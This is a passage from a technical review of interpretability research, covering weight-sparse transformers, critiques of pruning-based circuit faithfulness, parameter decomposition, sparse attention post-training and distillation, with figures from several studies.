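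Gao and colleagues got the model to make both mistakes. The complete model's failures on long lists varied closely with the strength of the nesting signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they use some kind of average too, although nobody traced their circuits to check.

The diagram of this circuit has only seven nodes and four edges. It leaves out 283 edges between the circuit's six main channels and the rest of the network, as well as 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without first knowing the task.

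Some of what they left out was redundant. A head in layer 3 does nearly the same calculation as the one in layer 2 and adds to its output. They removed the layer 3 head and strengthened the layer 2 signal to compensate, but they warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition. To check, they replaced layer 3's contribution in the full model with a multiple of layer 2's. This raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for removing the contribution altogether, so layer 3's contribution was mostly a copy. A network with very few nonzero weights can therefore still use some of them to duplicate a calculation.

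The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, is only partly readable. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the variable. Later, another head uses the name to find that place and copies the variable's type back. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

### Circuits that the model does not use

In February, LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast of forum posts read aloud, carried Jacob Drori's critique of this work. Drori had trained his own sparse and dense transformers on short, simple stories and written his own version of the pruning method.

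Much of the original result held up in Drori's tests. On two of his three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found four signs that the models might not actually work the way the circuits did.

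Pruning can create a behaviour through the choice of what to delete, as Drori showed with a nonsense task. The model normally continues "when Leo went home," with "he" and "when Mia went home," with "she". Drori used the pruning method to look for a circuit that instead gives "is" for male names and "when" for female names. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder than the real one, which needed about 10 nodes, but 30 is still very small for something the model has no reason to do.

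The pruned circuits also left out parts of the real computation. In one pronoun circuit, the full model's attention head attends to the earlier name, but the pruned version had no queries or keys, so its head attended equally to every token. It still produced the right answer because its remaining values were large for names and almost zero for other words. A reader of this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to attend to the name.

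Pruning could also change what a node represented. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The last problem appeared on new inputs. Drori used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because it refers to Leo. During pruning, the two names always had different genders, so two rules worked equally well:

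| Names | Correct word | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Mia, Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo, Peter | him | him | her |
| Mia, Rita | her | her | him |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they were the same, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender. They followed a rule that fitted the examples but wasn't the one the full model used, and which rule pruning found depended on the random starting point.

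### How LayerNorm helps small circuits cheat

LayerNorm's rescaling may be part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, a simpler version that doesn't subtract the mean but still allows the same trick.

Suppose many nodes in the full model each contribute a little towards the right answer. Their contributions total 10, while everything else in the residual stream contributes 100 in other directions. Rescaling divides by the overall length, √(10² + 100²) ≈ 100.5, so the contribution towards the right answer becomes 0.10.

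Now suppose pruning keeps one of these nodes, which contributes 1, and removes nearly everything else, so that only 2 is left in other directions. The overall length is then √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2, and the push becomes 0.45. That is more than four times the original push, from a tenth of the signal. If rescaling had still divided by 100.5, the push would have been only 0.01, and pruning would have had to keep more nodes.

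Drori's measurements fit this account. The activations entering the last LayerNorm were smaller in the pruned models, so the rescaling amplified them more.

He then froze LayerNorm by reusing the full model's scaling factors in the pruned circuit. Reaching a given loss took much larger circuits, but freezing did not reliably make them more faithful. On sentences with two names of the same gender, circuits from the larger model did better with LayerNorm frozen, but circuits from a smaller model did worse. LayerNorm is therefore only one of several ways a pruned circuit can reach a low loss without being faithful to the full model.

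### How much of the original result survives?

Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning method and makes no claim about whether sparse training is worthwhile. His results show that a small circuit with a low loss, even one that is easy to read, may not be what the model uses. The necessity test doesn't settle whether the model uses the circuit, because a node can be essential to the full model and still serve a different function there than in the pruned circuit.

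This affects the 16-fold difference in circuit size, which was measured with the same kind of pruning. The figure compares the smallest sets of nodes that can do a task on their own in sparse and dense models. The difference may or may not be the same for the circuits the models actually use. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a stricter method, which would answer this directly.

His examples also come from a looser form of pruning than the original. He set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their average because this usually gave smaller circuits. He now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes in the circuit that matches a pronoun to a name.

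The string and bracket circuits are better supported than the 16-fold figure, because some of the evidence for them comes from the unpruned models. A circuit that was only an artefact of pruning would be unlikely to predict that the unpruned model fails on long lists, or that its failures vary with the strength of one particular signal.

Researchers have proposed several stricter tests:

- *Freezing LayerNorm* closes the loophole described above but leaves others open.
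- *Ablating random subsets* targets circuits that depend on a lucky combination of deletions. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit both matter in the full model, but their effects cancel when both are ablated. The standard test always ablates both and misses the problem. If the test sometimes ablates only one of them, performance changes and the problem shows.
- *Ablating the worst subset* goes further by having an adversary choose what to remove. An adversary that is free to choose differently for every input can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. One solution is to make it pick a single set of nodes for a whole batch of inputs.
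- *Causal scrubbing* tests the explanation as well as the circuit. If two activations supposedly mean the same thing, swapping them should make no difference. If a node is supposedly irrelevant, it should be possible to replace its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, its requirement for irrelevant nodes was already much harder to meet than ablation with averages. They tested whether activations were interchangeable by allowing each node in a circuit only two values, "on" and "off". This often worked, but the results were noisy. Some nodes need more than two values, such as one in the bracket task that distinguishes between no list, a flat list and a nested list.

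They still defend ablating with averages. They argue that unnatural activations should usually make a circuit perform worse, so averages are more likely to make circuits look too large than too small. Drori's nonsense task is a counterexample, at least for ablation with zeros.

### Can single weights be described?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the problem of unfaithful circuits by not extracting any. They have a language model write a short rule for when a weight matters, and test the rule on the full model with new text. Their study includes one model from Gao and colleagues, which they test on public Python code, and two from Drori.

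| Model | Weights whose rule passed on one new sample | Weights whose rule held up across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The table excludes zero weights, which need no explanation. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), a conference version of the study, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one new sample. The last column is the better guide, because a single sample makes the dense models look better than they are. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between weights. In Pythia-70m it was 47%, so about half of the variation depended on which text the researchers used.

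The rules worked best for weights that strongly affected the model's predictions. In the sparse models, about a quarter of these weights had a reliable rule. The dense models had hardly any weights with such a strong effect, perhaps because they spread each computation over many more connections.

One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that different weights respond to numbers with one, two or three digits. Other sparse neurons can have many more input weights. A neuron in Drori's sparse model that responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered" has 86. The 20 strongest include some that respond to speech verbs and others that suppress the neuron for verbs like "thought". The effects of the other 66 were too small to measure.

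Most of the rules are very simple, such as "the current token is a digit", and they can only refer to nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. A rule based only on the current token failed completely for this weight, because the same quote mark can open or close a string. A rule that could also use the eight preceding tokens passed. Other weights may have clear roles that no rule of this kind can express.

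The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules, and differed by up to about 30 percentage points across the four language models the researchers tried. The four networks ranked in the same order every time, so the ranking is far more certain than the exact percentages.

### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both for training and for use. The main reason is that the fast units on a graphics chip multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't easily skip zeros scattered through a block. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible units that handle scattered weights better. Training also calculates an update for every weight, including those that end up as zero, and many neurons stop contributing anything during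 training.

Gao and colleagues expect better software to make sparse models of this kind more efficient, but think they can never match dense ones. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still list both problems as unsolved.

For these reasons, Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will train the most advanced models this way. Their goal is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They have also begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between the two. They suggest that a sparse model could also cover only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

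Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried sparse training at a somewhat larger scale in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They trained a sparse version of GPT-2 Small, with 26.8 million nonzero weights in its main layers, on 2.9 billion tokens to compare it with their own method, which rewrites the weights of an existing dense model. On a number-comparison task and a pronoun task, the sparse version's circuits were about as good as those from the rewritten model. On two other tasks, including the "Mary and John" sentences, removing the circuit made almost no difference or even improved performance, so the supposed circuits were not necessary for those tasks.

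This result is a reason for caution about larger models, but it does not fully test the original method. About a third of the weights in this model were nonzero, compared with one in a thousand in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also did not restrict the activations, and they chose each circuit by ranking units by their estimated effect. Gao and colleagues had found that this kind of ranking gives much larger circuits than a learned search.

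### Do sparse and dense models work alike?

If nobody will build the most capable models with mostly zero weights, the value of sparse models depends partly on what they reveal about dense ones. Gao and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the two are similar. Tokens that are hard for a sparse model to predict also tend to be hard for a dense one, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But two models can do badly on the same tokens and still compute their predictions in different ways.

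Sheng and Fu (2026) looked at the circuits themselves in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with about 416 million weights, of which 0% to 90% were zero, to predict the next step in short logical proofs. The proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They grouped the connections in each circuit by layer and type, then measured how much the ten most important groups overlapped between the two models. The overlap was 16%, about the same as the 15.5% expected by chance. For attention heads, the overlap was about 3% when they broke tied scores at random. It had first appeared to be 67% because many heads had tied scores and the analysis had listed tied heads in the same fixed order for both models.

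A map of the sparse model's circuit therefore doesn't describe the dense model's circuit. The two models may still run similar algorithms, since different components can do the same job. In one pair of circuits that Sheng and Fu mapped, information took the same general route through different components.

Circuits in the sparse model also appear to do separate jobs. Some proofs combine several logical rules, and some nodes appeared in the circuits for these combined proofs but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Removing those nodes cut accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed above 99%.

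### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

Limiting how many neurons can be active is another way to make neurons readable. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) did this in *Sparse Transformer* while keeping the weights dense. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the 8 with the strongest activations affect a given token.

As a test of how readable the neurons were, a language model described when each neuron is active and then used this description to predict whether it would be active in new text. The predictions were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model of the same width reached 67%, so most of the improvement came from the restriction on activity rather than the extra neurons.

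Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a layer can go from 64 active neurons to 8 and keep the same loss if it is made only about 2.3 times as wide. This estimate comes from small models trained on simple stories.

Their circuits also have few neurons. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave to its predicted word, and the median was 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prediction, while those of Gao and colleagues cover a whole task. The single-prediction circuits are also much denser, because every neuron has 256 input weights and 256 output weights. Twelve neurons therefore have 6,144 weights, compared with the 9 edges of the string-closing circuit. Sparse activations make it easier to see what each neuron responds to, but only sparse weights leave few enough connections to trace how it computes its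 response.

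## Can a network that is already trained be simplified afterwards?

Most networks that people want to understand already exist and are dense, so simplifying them would be more useful than training sparse ones from scratch. Pruning deletes some weights and leaves the rest in place, while rewriting expresses the weights in another form, usually with new units.

Suppose a layer has four inputs and four outputs, and all 16 weights are 1, so every output is the sum of the inputs. If we delete two of the four weights going into each output, eight weights remain, but each output becomes the sum of only two inputs. If we instead route the inputs through a new unit that adds them up and passes the total to all four outputs, we also need only eight weights, and the outputs stay the same. The layer's function was simple from the start, although you couldn't see this from any of its original units.

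### What pruning does to the weights

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Jonathan Frankle and David Bau, 2019) found that pruning made individual neurons in image classifiers no easier to interpret. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) came to the same conclusion. Daniel Filan and colleagues (2020 and 2021) studied the arrangement of the weights instead and found that pruning made simple fully connected networks more modular. The neurons split more cleanly into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Pruning didn't have this effect in small convolutional networks, a type used to process images.

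Siyu Zhang reviews this history in *Sparse but Not Simpler* and asks whether more modular weights also mean simpler decisions. Zhang mainly tested DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned it to compress the whole model, mostly with Wanda, a method that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.1 on an input of strength 10 scores 1, so it ranks above a weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 1, which scores 0.5.

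Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights, then trained the remaining ones for two more passes through the data to recover accuracy. Some models learned from the correct labels and others from the original model's outputs.

This extra training can change a model even without pruning, so Zhang also gave an unpruned copy the same training on labels as a control. In the original model, the neurons that mattered most for a class scored 0.853 on a measure of how well they separate that class from the others, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.791 in the 70% pruned model and 0.773 in the unpruned copy, so the drop came from the extra training rather than pruning.

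To measure modularity, Zhang split the units of each MLP block into 12 groups and added up the share of each group's connection strength that leads out of the group. The modularity gap is how much lower this total is than in copies of the network with shuffled weights. Pruning 70% of the weights with Wanda doubled the gap, and pruning 90% nearly quadrupled it. Most of the increase came from the positions of the deleted weights. When the shuffled copies kept the zeros in the same places, the gap for the 70% pruned model was 0.33 instead of 0.54, close to the original model's 0.27.

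### The circuits stay the same size

For each of 100 classes, such as alligators, Zhang then looked for a circuit that reproduces the model's decision about whether an image shows that class. The model has 74,160 nodes, most of which are single neurons or single entries in a layer's input or output. The search is based on the one from Gao and colleagues, with a limit on the LayerNorm rescaling that can make small circuits look better than they are. It also aims to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels.

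Zhang used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, to measure how well each circuit reproduces its model. If a model detects an alligator in 10 out of 100 images, a circuit that always outputs "no" agrees with it 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. For each class, Zhang trimmed every model's circuit to the same kappa, which averaged 0.69 across classes.

| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit's share of all nodes | Circuit's weights, as a share of the original model's weights |
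|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% pruned | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | about 7% |
| 90% pruned | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | about 2.5% |

After pruning, the models in the table were trained further on labels. Pruned models trained on the original model's outputs instead had circuits of about the same size, at 15.6% and 15.9% of the nodes. The differences in circuit size from the original model are small but larger than variation between classes would explain. The extra training accounts for some of the growth. In a separate comparison, it added 0.24 percentage points without pruning, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Simply deleting the smallest weights made the circuits 2.1 points larger. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many of their nodes after pruning as before.

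The last column of the table gives the opposite impression. A circuit in the 70% pruned model contains 24.2% of the surviving weights, a slightly larger share than in the original model. Only 30% of the weights survive, so the circuit has about 7% as many weights as the whole original model (24.2% of 30%). That is about a third as many as the circuit had before pruning, because the whole model also has about a third as many.

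Fewer weights per node could still make each node easier to read, but pruning 70% or 90% of the weights leaves many in place. An MLP neuron in this model starts with 768 input weights and keeps about 230 after 70% pruning, or 77 after 90%. The neuron that responds to numbers in Gao and colleagues' sparse model has nine.

### How the search can reverse the result

Several reasonable-looking choices would have changed the comparison:

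- *Matching raw agreement instead of kappa* shrinks the circuits of one 90% pruned model from 15.9% to 14.2% of the nodes, slightly below the original model's.
- *Allowing LayerNorm to rescale freely* also makes pruned circuits look smaller. In a test on 20 classes, those of a 90% pruned model came out 2.3 points smaller than the original's instead of 0.3 points larger, though neither difference was reliable.
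- *Showing the search all the images of a class first, then the others*, has the opposite effect. The same model's circuits came out 6.1 points larger than the original's, compared with 1.5 points when the images were in random order.
- *Training circuits on labels* lets them learn rules that the model doesn't use. When Zhang asked for circuits that respond to an unrelated class, the search found some that were 92.9% accurate with 19% of the nodes, much like Drori's circuits for a nonsense task.

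The small increase in circuit size may be partly an artefact of the ablation method. Pruned models are more fragile, so they may need larger circuits to stay accurate under ablation. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of the nodes with their average values, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned models kept about half and the 90% pruned models kept almost none. When Zhang instead replaced nodes with their values on other images, the increase in circuit size disappeared for a 90% pruned model but not for a 70% pruned one.

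The conclusion that pruning doesn't make circuits smaller is better supported, because none of the alternative settings reliably shrank them. But 15% is a poor guide to how many nodes a decision needs, because with a stronger penalty on size, the search found equally faithful circuits for the original model with about 7 percentage points fewer nodes. The pruned models' circuits shrank by a similar amount. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) introduces another search method for vision transformers, which finds circuits with about a tenth as many edges as the best older method needs for similar accuracy.

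### Putting deleted weights back

Zhang also tested whether the original model's circuits contain what each class depends on. The test used a model that had lost 70% of its weights in one step and had not been trained since. For one class at a time, Zhang restored deleted weights that join two nodes in that class's circuit. This restored about 4% of the model's weights on average and undid 93% of the damage, measured by the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights among random nodes, or in the circuits of other classes, undid at most 42%. Pruning had cut the model's accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%.

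This is stronger evidence for the circuits than ablation alone, because all the nodes outside the circuit remain active. It also shows that the classes relied on many of the deleted weights. Zhang did not repeat the test on circuits from the pruned models, so there is less reason to trust those circuits.

### Making attention sparse after training

Rewriting methods can create new units or let the network rearrange itself. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, where they continued training an existing language model with a penalty on attention. Unlike most of the studies above, they count an edge as a link through which an attention head moves information from one position in the text to another.

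An ordinary attention head gives every earlier position at least a little weight. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each link, which is either open or shut, and the head's query and key determine how likely it is to be open. A shut gate reduces the attention to exactly zero. Training then aims to

minimise the expected number of open gates, while keeping the loss at or below a target

The penalty on open gates automatically strengthens when the model predicts text better than the target requires and weakens when it predicts worse.

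In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the links remained open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, 0.44% remained open and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Draye and colleagues counted how many parts of each model they needed to account for 90% of its preference for the right answer. Copying a string of letters took 61 attention heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. Across the other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

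The reduction in links has the same weakness as Zhang's count of weights. Sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open links in total, so almost any circuit in it will have fewer links. The number of heads is better evidence, because the model still has all its heads and could have kept spreading the task over many of them.

The same approach makes individual predictions easier to trace. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the researchers traced how information about "large" reaches the prediction "small". Most of the effect passed through five heads in the sparse model and more than forty in the original.

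However, the sparse model is a new network. The extra training could change all of GPT-2's weights, and in OLMo it added smaller trained corrections. Draye and colleagues describe this training as letting the model reorganise its connections. They trained the models to keep their outputs close to the originals', but two networks can compute similar outputs in different ways. The nine heads therefore explain how the sparse model copies letters, but understanding how the original GPT-2 does it still requires examining 61 heads.

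### Splitting a matrix into two sparse ones

Yan and colleagues do with real weight matrices what the new unit did in the four-input example. They replace a matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, which both contain many zeros. Each new unit between them reads some of the inputs through A and writes to some of the outputs through B. The objective is to

minimise the average squared difference between hW and hAB, with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

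where h is a list of activations that enter the matrix when the model reads sample text. The procedure improves A while holding B fixed, then improves B while holding A fixed, and each time it sets all but the largest entries to zero.

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small. They needed only a few thousand tokens of sample text, while methods that train a replacement network need about a million. On four tasks, the circuits they found had fewer units and edges than those in equally accurate replacements. They obtained similar results for one matrix in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B.

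To check whether sparsity was responsible, they split the GPT-2 matrix into two dense matrices whose product was exactly W. These versions needed more edges for the same performance. This is partly by construction, since every unit in a dense split connects to nearly all the inputs and outputs, but it shows that splitting a matrix is not enough to produce circuits with few connections.

When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse ones, the small errors added up and the loss reached 3.90. They then trained the nonzero entries on ordinary text, keeping the zeros fixed, which lowered the loss to 3.44. This was close to the 3.45 reached by the sparse model they had trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. Rewriting the trained model took about 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch.

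How much the result explains about GPT-2 depends on the version. When only one matrix is replaced, the rest of GPT-2 is unchanged, and the new matrix does nearly the same thing as the old one on typical text. The full version has been trained to make good predictions, whether or not it makes them in the same way as GPT-2. Only the fixed pattern of zeros and the unchanged parts, such as the token encodings, still link it to the original.

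Yan and colleagues used a unit from their rewritten matrix to edit the original one so that GPT-2 would prefer "down" to "left" after "The opposite of up is". The edit worked and had very little effect on seven unrelated prompts, which suggests that the unit corresponds to something real in the original weights. This is only one example, though, and an edit based directly on the prompt's own activations worked better.

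The units are also not unique, because many pairs of sparse matrices have nearly the same product. The pair the procedure finds can depend on the sample text, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries allowed.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition doesn't change the network. It looks for a way to write the existing weights as a sum:

original weights = piece 1 + piece 2 + … + remainder

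There are endless ways to split a network into pieces, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the attribution-based version in January 2025. This version looks for the pieces that give the shortest description of what the network does on each input, so each piece should be simple and each input should need only a few. It estimates which pieces an input uses by computing attributions, which approximate how much the output depends on each piece. But every piece is as large as the whole network, so the method needs too much memory for all but small models.

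Later in 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, made the pieces much smaller. Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, where it detects one pattern of activations and writes one pattern in response. To test the pieces, the new version uses a second neural network to predict how important each one is for a given input. It then removes a random amount of each piece predicted to be unimportant and penalises any change in the output.

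Removing pieces at random can miss the combinations that do the most damage, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary that searches for them. It also penalises pieces that are active often, because a single piece sometimes did two unrelated jobs.

The requirement that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition could contain one made-up piece for every training text, each producing the right output for that text and nothing else. It would reproduce the network perfectly with one piece at a time, but it would fail the requirement because the other pieces interfere as soon as some of them are switched back on.

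Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and the method used about 10,000 of them. Predicting a token required an average of 205 pieces across all layers. Allowing more pieces did not increase the number in use, which suggests the method was not simply dividing the same calculation more finely.

Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. One responds to words like "and", "or" and "but". A pair of them makes the model attend to the previous token, and works across several attention heads. When the researchers removed one of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. An analysis that treated each head as a unit would have split this mechanism among several heads.

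Parameter decomposition has the best claim of any rewriting method to explain the original network, because its pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights. But the short explanation, which uses only the important pieces for each input, is less accurate than the full sum. It gives a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model and 2.72 for all the pieces without the remainder. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

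The adversary also found serious failures. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far removing supposedly unimportant pieces changed the model's predictions, using a scale on which 0 means no change. The adversary caused a change of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most about 11. Removing the wrong combination of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore still ruin the output. The researchers don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can also exploit harmless noise, but they expect much more robustness is possible.

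Yan and colleagues applied the standard form of the method to a single matrix in GPT-2 Small, but it did not reproduce the model well enough to be included in their comparison of circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have explained which weights matter for a prediction but not yet how the pieces interact inside the MLP neurons, where the network's nonlinear calculations take place.

### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

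Gao and colleagues tried another way of applying sparse training to existing models. They took a trained dense model and trained a sparse one alongside it, connecting the two with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back.

The training has several goals at once:

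1. The sparse model has to predict text well.
2. The encoders and decoders have to predict one model's activations from the other's.
3. Mixed runs have to work. A run might start in the dense model, cross a bridge and finish in the sparse model, or the other way round, and its output should match the dense model's.

Mixed runs tie the two models together more closely than ordinary distillation, which compares only their final outputs. The models must match at every layer in what information is available and how later layers use it.

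Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes single quotes from double quotes. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, calculated the change that would make the sparse channel indicate a single quote, and used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote.

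A second test used a channel that marks lines of code that should end in a colon, such as those starting with "while". Changing it made the dense model more likely to predict a colon after "return True", where a new line belongs, but the effect was weaker.

The sparse model is a new network, and these experiments only partly establish that it explains the dense one. They show that the dense model contains a direction with roughly the same meaning as the sparse channel and that later layers respond to it, but not that the dense model computes the quote type in the same steps. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and two successful examples in a small model are too few to tell how often the translation would fail.

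### Why does pruning fail where other methods succeed?

Zhang suggests that training can organise a network's computation around sparsity, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Wanda scores each weight separately, so nothing in its scoring favours simple circuits. The training after pruning keeps the deleted weights at zero and rewards only accuracy.

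The small circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models fit this idea. So does a 2025 study by Satvik Golechha and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks to have modular weights and, according to Zhang, obtained smaller circuits for each class. The restoration experiment also fits, because the pruning damage was concentrated in circuits that already existed in the dense model.

The results from Draye and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't have to be sparse from the start. They began with fully trained models and still reduced the number of heads involved in a task. Unlike pruning, their method continues training the model and rewards it for using fewer connections. This supports Zhang's idea, but it means that a computation organised by dense training can still be reorganised later.

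The results from Yan and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this explanation. They found small circuits by rewriting a single matrix, without training the network, so the computation could not have reorganised. Zhang notes that their method creates new units, while pruning keeps the old ones. This suggests another explanation, that parts of a dense network's computation may already be fairly simple but are spread across its neurons and heads in a way that hides this. Pruning would fail in that case too, just as deleting weights failed in the four-input example. Bushnaq and colleagues support this second explanation, because they found an attention mechanism spread across several heads and did not change the network to find it.

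Zhang's models and Gao and colleagues' are also hard to compare directly. Zhang used images and kept at least a tenth of the weights, while Gao and colleagues used code, kept as few as one weight in a thousand and limited the activations as well. The 16-fold difference between sparse and dense language models is in the number of edges, so some of it may come from the same arithmetic that made Zhang's pruned circuits look small. The string-closing circuit has only 12 nodes, which suggests that sparse training reduces nodes too, but an average over all 20 tasks would be more convincing.

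Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. If its circuits had clearly fewer nodes than those of a pruned model with the same sparsity and similar accuracy, the difference would probably come from how the network became sparse. If not, the success with language models might be due to their simpler tasks, much greater sparsity or limited activations.

Two additions would make this experiment more informative. The first is a model that starts from the trained dense weights and gradually becomes sparse, with deleted weights able to return, as in Gao and colleagues' training. If its circuits were as small as those of the model trained from scratch, the network's reorganisation during training would matter more than its starting weights. The second is to split the original vision transformer's matrices with Yan and colleagues' method and search for class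 circuits among the new units. If those circuits were small, the model's decisions would be simpler than they look when traced through the original neurons.

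## Is a smaller or distilled network easier to understand?

Zhang pruned up to 90% of the weights in vision transformers but kept all their layers. Distillation can shrink a network further, because the student can have far fewer layers or neurons than the teacher. A smaller network has fewer parts to study, but each part may do more.

### How distillation works

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the only target is the token that actually came next. In distillation, the target is the teacher model's full set of probabilities, which also shows how much probability the teacher gave each of the other tokens.

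Small probabilities have little influence on training, so it is common to divide all the scores by a number called the temperature first. For three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, give the standard objective, which is to minimise the average over the training texts of

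sum over tokens of: teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The formula compares only the networks' outputs, so a student could match its teacher on every possible input and still run a different algorithm. In practice the match is approximate and covers only the training texts, so the student can differ even more. For example, it may learn a shortcut that works only on those texts.

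### What changes inside the student

Haskins and Adams compared three students with their teachers: DistilGPT-2 with GPT-2, DistilBERT with BERT, and the roughly 4-billion-parameter Minitron with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher.

Their main task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They measured performance as the score of the correct next number minus the score of the last number in the text. To find each model's circuit, they ablated attention heads and MLP layers one at a time and kept those whose loss cut performance by at least 20%. They then worked out what the important heads do and matched them between GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2:

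| What the head does | Effect of ablation in GPT-2 | Effect in DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers in the sequence | −33% | −88% |
| Copies the numbers to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Helps work out the next number | −35% | −78% |
| Detects repeated elements | −28% | No such head found |

The MLP layers changed too. Two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 help compute the next number, and a single layer in DistilGPT-2 appears to do the work of both. Another layer in GPT-2 wrongly pushes the model towards repeating the last number, and DistilGPT-2 has no close equivalent.

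The students were more fragile in all three pairs. Ablating one component reduced performance by an average of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT-2. The figures were 6.3% and 16.9% for the BERT pair, and 0.8% and 2.2% for the Llama pair. The students have half as many components, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. It might make each component matter about twice as much, whereas the students' performance drops were 2.6 to 4 times as large. Haskins and Adams also expect the students to cope less well with unfamiliar inputs, but they measured only the effects of ablation.

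Fragility may help an analyst. Backups can hide what a component contributes, as they did when Chen and colleagues deleted three edges from GPT-2 one at a time, so a student with fewer backups should give clearer results.

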